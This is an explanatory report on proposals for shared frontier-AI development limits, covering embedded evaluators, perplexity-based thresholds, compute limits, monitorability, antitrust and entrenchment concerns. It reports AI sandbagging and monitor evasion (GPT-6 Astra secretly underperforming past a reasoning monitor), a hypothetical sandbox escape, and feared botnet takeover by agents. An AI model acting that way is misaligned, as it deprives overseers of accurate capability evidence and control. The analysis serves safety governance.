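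Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. As with bank examiners, the main advantage is that someone with an employee's access can watch how staff use a model over months, ask about incidents, and compare what the company says in public with what its researchers say to each other. Apollo Research, by contrast, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Someone with an employee's access can also find out that a model exists, which no outsider can do if the company keeps it secret.

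METR cannot order a company to change its behaviour, as a bank regulator can, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining. If its staff concluded that an internal model was too dangerous to use, they could tell Anthropic's leaders and publish a report, but they could not stop the company from using it.

The limits on publication matter most for models that the public never sees. Suppose an evaluator finds that an internal model repeatedly escaped its sandbox. Anthropic could reasonably redact the method, which would help attackers or rivals. If a company also redacted how often the model escaped, readers could not judge the danger or check the claim on a public model. Delaying publication can do similar damage, because a warning about a model that is speeding up AI research may be of little use three months later, when the company has already used that model to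 build the next one.

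## Proposals for thresholds that all developers would share

If only one developer holds back a model, it can lose customers and influence while its rivals carry on. For this reason, Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that all frontier developers would follow.

The idea had gained support over the summer. In June an essay from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. By the end of July, OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying after the Hugging Face break-in, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

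### What the companies proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to control it. He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with more capable agents. Within six to 12 months, he wrote, a group of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

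Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training. His plan starts with having evaluators work inside each company, which Anthropic did without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

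Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier development as a whole, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

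On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers commit not to cross "common limits" until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other measurements. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models beyond those limits, and how to challenge their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses them, including internally.

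Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". OpenAI could indeed use the words "evolving" and "sufficient" to justify almost any decision. A limit that rises as safeguards improve can still restrain a company, but only if someone outside the company decides when it rises.

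Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. According to oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic would track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

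| Proposal | What it would limit | Trigger | What a developer must show | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The pace of progress, especially when AI builds AI | Progress that outruns safety work | Enough time spent on alignment and safeguards | Embedded evaluators, eventually required by law |
| Pachocki | Development past a set level | Perplexity and other measurements | A milestone in monitoring AI behaviour | Developers, under shared transparency standards |
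| Altman and Brockman | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | Successive capability thresholds | Sufficient safeguards | Not named in their two principles |
| Kaplan | Recursive self-improvement without human oversight | Several measures combined | Continued human oversight | Developers that share their data |

All four proposals would apply before release. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would break its commitment by training a model past the limit too early, even if it never released the model.

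### How perplexity works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. For each of *N* tokens, evaluators take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then calculate

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

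and

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has two tokens to predict, and the model gives the right ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is (ln 2 + ln 8) ÷ 2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures the loss on a sample of its own code and publishes it as log-perplexity. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored about 0.904, a perplexity of roughly 2.5. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He does not know what those capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them.

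With a limit on loss, nobody has to guess which dangerous skill will appear next, but it is hard to know where to set the limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, for example by dividing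 the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

The choice of text is a bigger obstacle. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the loss curves fall. A shared limit would need text that no developer had trained on, so an outside body would probably have to keep it secret.

### Why a limit on computing power would miss capable models

California and the European Union base their thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, but Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A 10²⁶ threshold like California's would not have affected them.

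In March 2025 Anthropic said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP but that future models would be much bigger. Its later models were far more capable, but most stayed below that threshold.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, better algorithms make computing power three times as effective. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to cover models with the same ability.

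OpenAI's loss data support the same conclusion. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's loss would take 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68, Pachocki's window, at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the new rate.

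The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. If gw is right, counting operations would have captured the part of the change that came from scaling up training, but not the part that came from the saved-up research.

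A cap on all the computing a company uses might work better than a limit on single training runs. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers such a cap because a company barred from training a more capable model can still accumulate better algorithms, then make a sudden jump in capability when the limit ends. Researchers need computing power to test those algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

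### What loss misses

Loss does not reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below, from oaoage, compare OpenAI models on loss and on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

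GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-best score. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years.

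Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift its score by changing how it arranges training or formats the test, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily worsen its perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate cheating is possible but thinks most other measures are easier to manipulate.

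Tests of ability capture the gains from both stages of training, but they depend on good elicitation and on models not deliberately underperforming. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to recursive self-improvement are also becoming harder to test. Developers can run many tests only after a model is trained, whereas they can use loss to forecast how strong it will be.

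Different measures of capability have already given conflicting results. In 2026, OpenAI's language-modeling loss broke sharply from its trend, but two indices based on ability tests did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Developers who combine several measures must therefore decide what to do when only one crosses its threshold. Stopping development whenever any one does will cause frequent false alarms, while waiting for all of them means development continues until the least sensitive measure crosses its threshold.

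### Monitorability as the first condition

Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He expects today's monitors to get worse as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

This condition comes first because every threshold based on test scores becomes less reliable if evaluators can't detect secret underperformance. When told to underperform secretly, GPT-6 Astra got past a monitor of its reasoning in about nine cases out of ten.

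Pachocki does not specify how good the new monitors must be. OpenAI has a candidate measure, g-mean², for which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code. It multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of bad cases and clears 80 percent of harmless ones scores 0.72. So does one that catches 72 percent and clears every harmless case, although it misses almost three times as many bad cases. A shared standard would therefore need a separate minimum for each share. It would also need to specify which kinds of misbehaviour count and whether the tested model is trying to hide them.

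Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers would have to wait indefinitely or accept weak evidence. OpenAI staff answered early criticism by saying they had not made a specific proposal, so these gaps may close. Until then, two companies could endorse the same limit and disagree about when they may cross it.

### Who would check

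A shared limit works only if companies reveal sensitive information. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

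Embedded evaluators can check such figures, but readers may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. For a shared limit, evaluators might only need to publish whether a company had crossed it, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement.

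Amodei likens these evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's voluntary arrangement does not provide such penalties, though Amodei's proposed law could.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint slowdown could look like a cartel. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. A common test resembles ordinary standard-setting, while a promise not to build better models restricts what they compete on. Kaplan says each company could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, which may reduce the risk, though a court could still infer an agreement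 from earlier discussions.

A safety motive might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects the views of antitrust experts, cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. Engineers had argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected the argument.

Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would help. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption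 a ruse.

Amodei accepts that some coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The legislation he proposed in November would avoid much of this legal difficulty, because companies would be obeying a public rule instead of making a private agreement.

### Developers who do not join

A shared limit does not restrain outsiders who want to catch up, as in the earlier example of two developers, so it gives its members only as much time as their lead. Suppose outsiders are six months behind and keep advancing at the same pace. If members pause for four months, they will still be two months ahead. If they pause for nine, outsiders will pass them and reach the dangerous level three months before the members resume.

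Open-weight models make a shared threshold harder to maintain. The best ones are some months behind the frontier, and a developer that releases one above the threshold cannot recall it. If the members of an agreement paused, they would still reduce the risk of losing control of their own models, but the pause would do less to prevent misuse. Developers outside the agreement might also slow down if they depend on distilling members' models.

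In reply, Amodei proposes combining agreement among democratic countries with export controls on advanced chips and talks with China. He argues that coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead, and he has welcomed a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Chip controls limit how many experiments outsiders can run, but Kaplan's figures weaken Amodei's argument because a developer can now train a frontier model with less computing power than many people assumed.

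### The charge of entrenchment

In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) warns against leaving regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what the critics fear.

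A limit on the most capable models would stop the leading companies first and let smaller ones catch up to the same level. The limit would not by itself protect the leaders, but the rules that come with it could. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. The leaders could also write the tests to suit their own methods, or seek an exemption for models they had already trained past the limit.

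Amodei answers that Anthropic has advocated regulation despite being accused of regulatory capture, and has given up revenue and some of its lead for its mission. Altman and Brockman say that competition gives people choice and helps keep power from becoming concentrated. Lawmakers could test these assurances by applying the costly duties only to companies near the limit, putting an independent body in charge of the tests, and refusing to exempt the leading companies' existing models.
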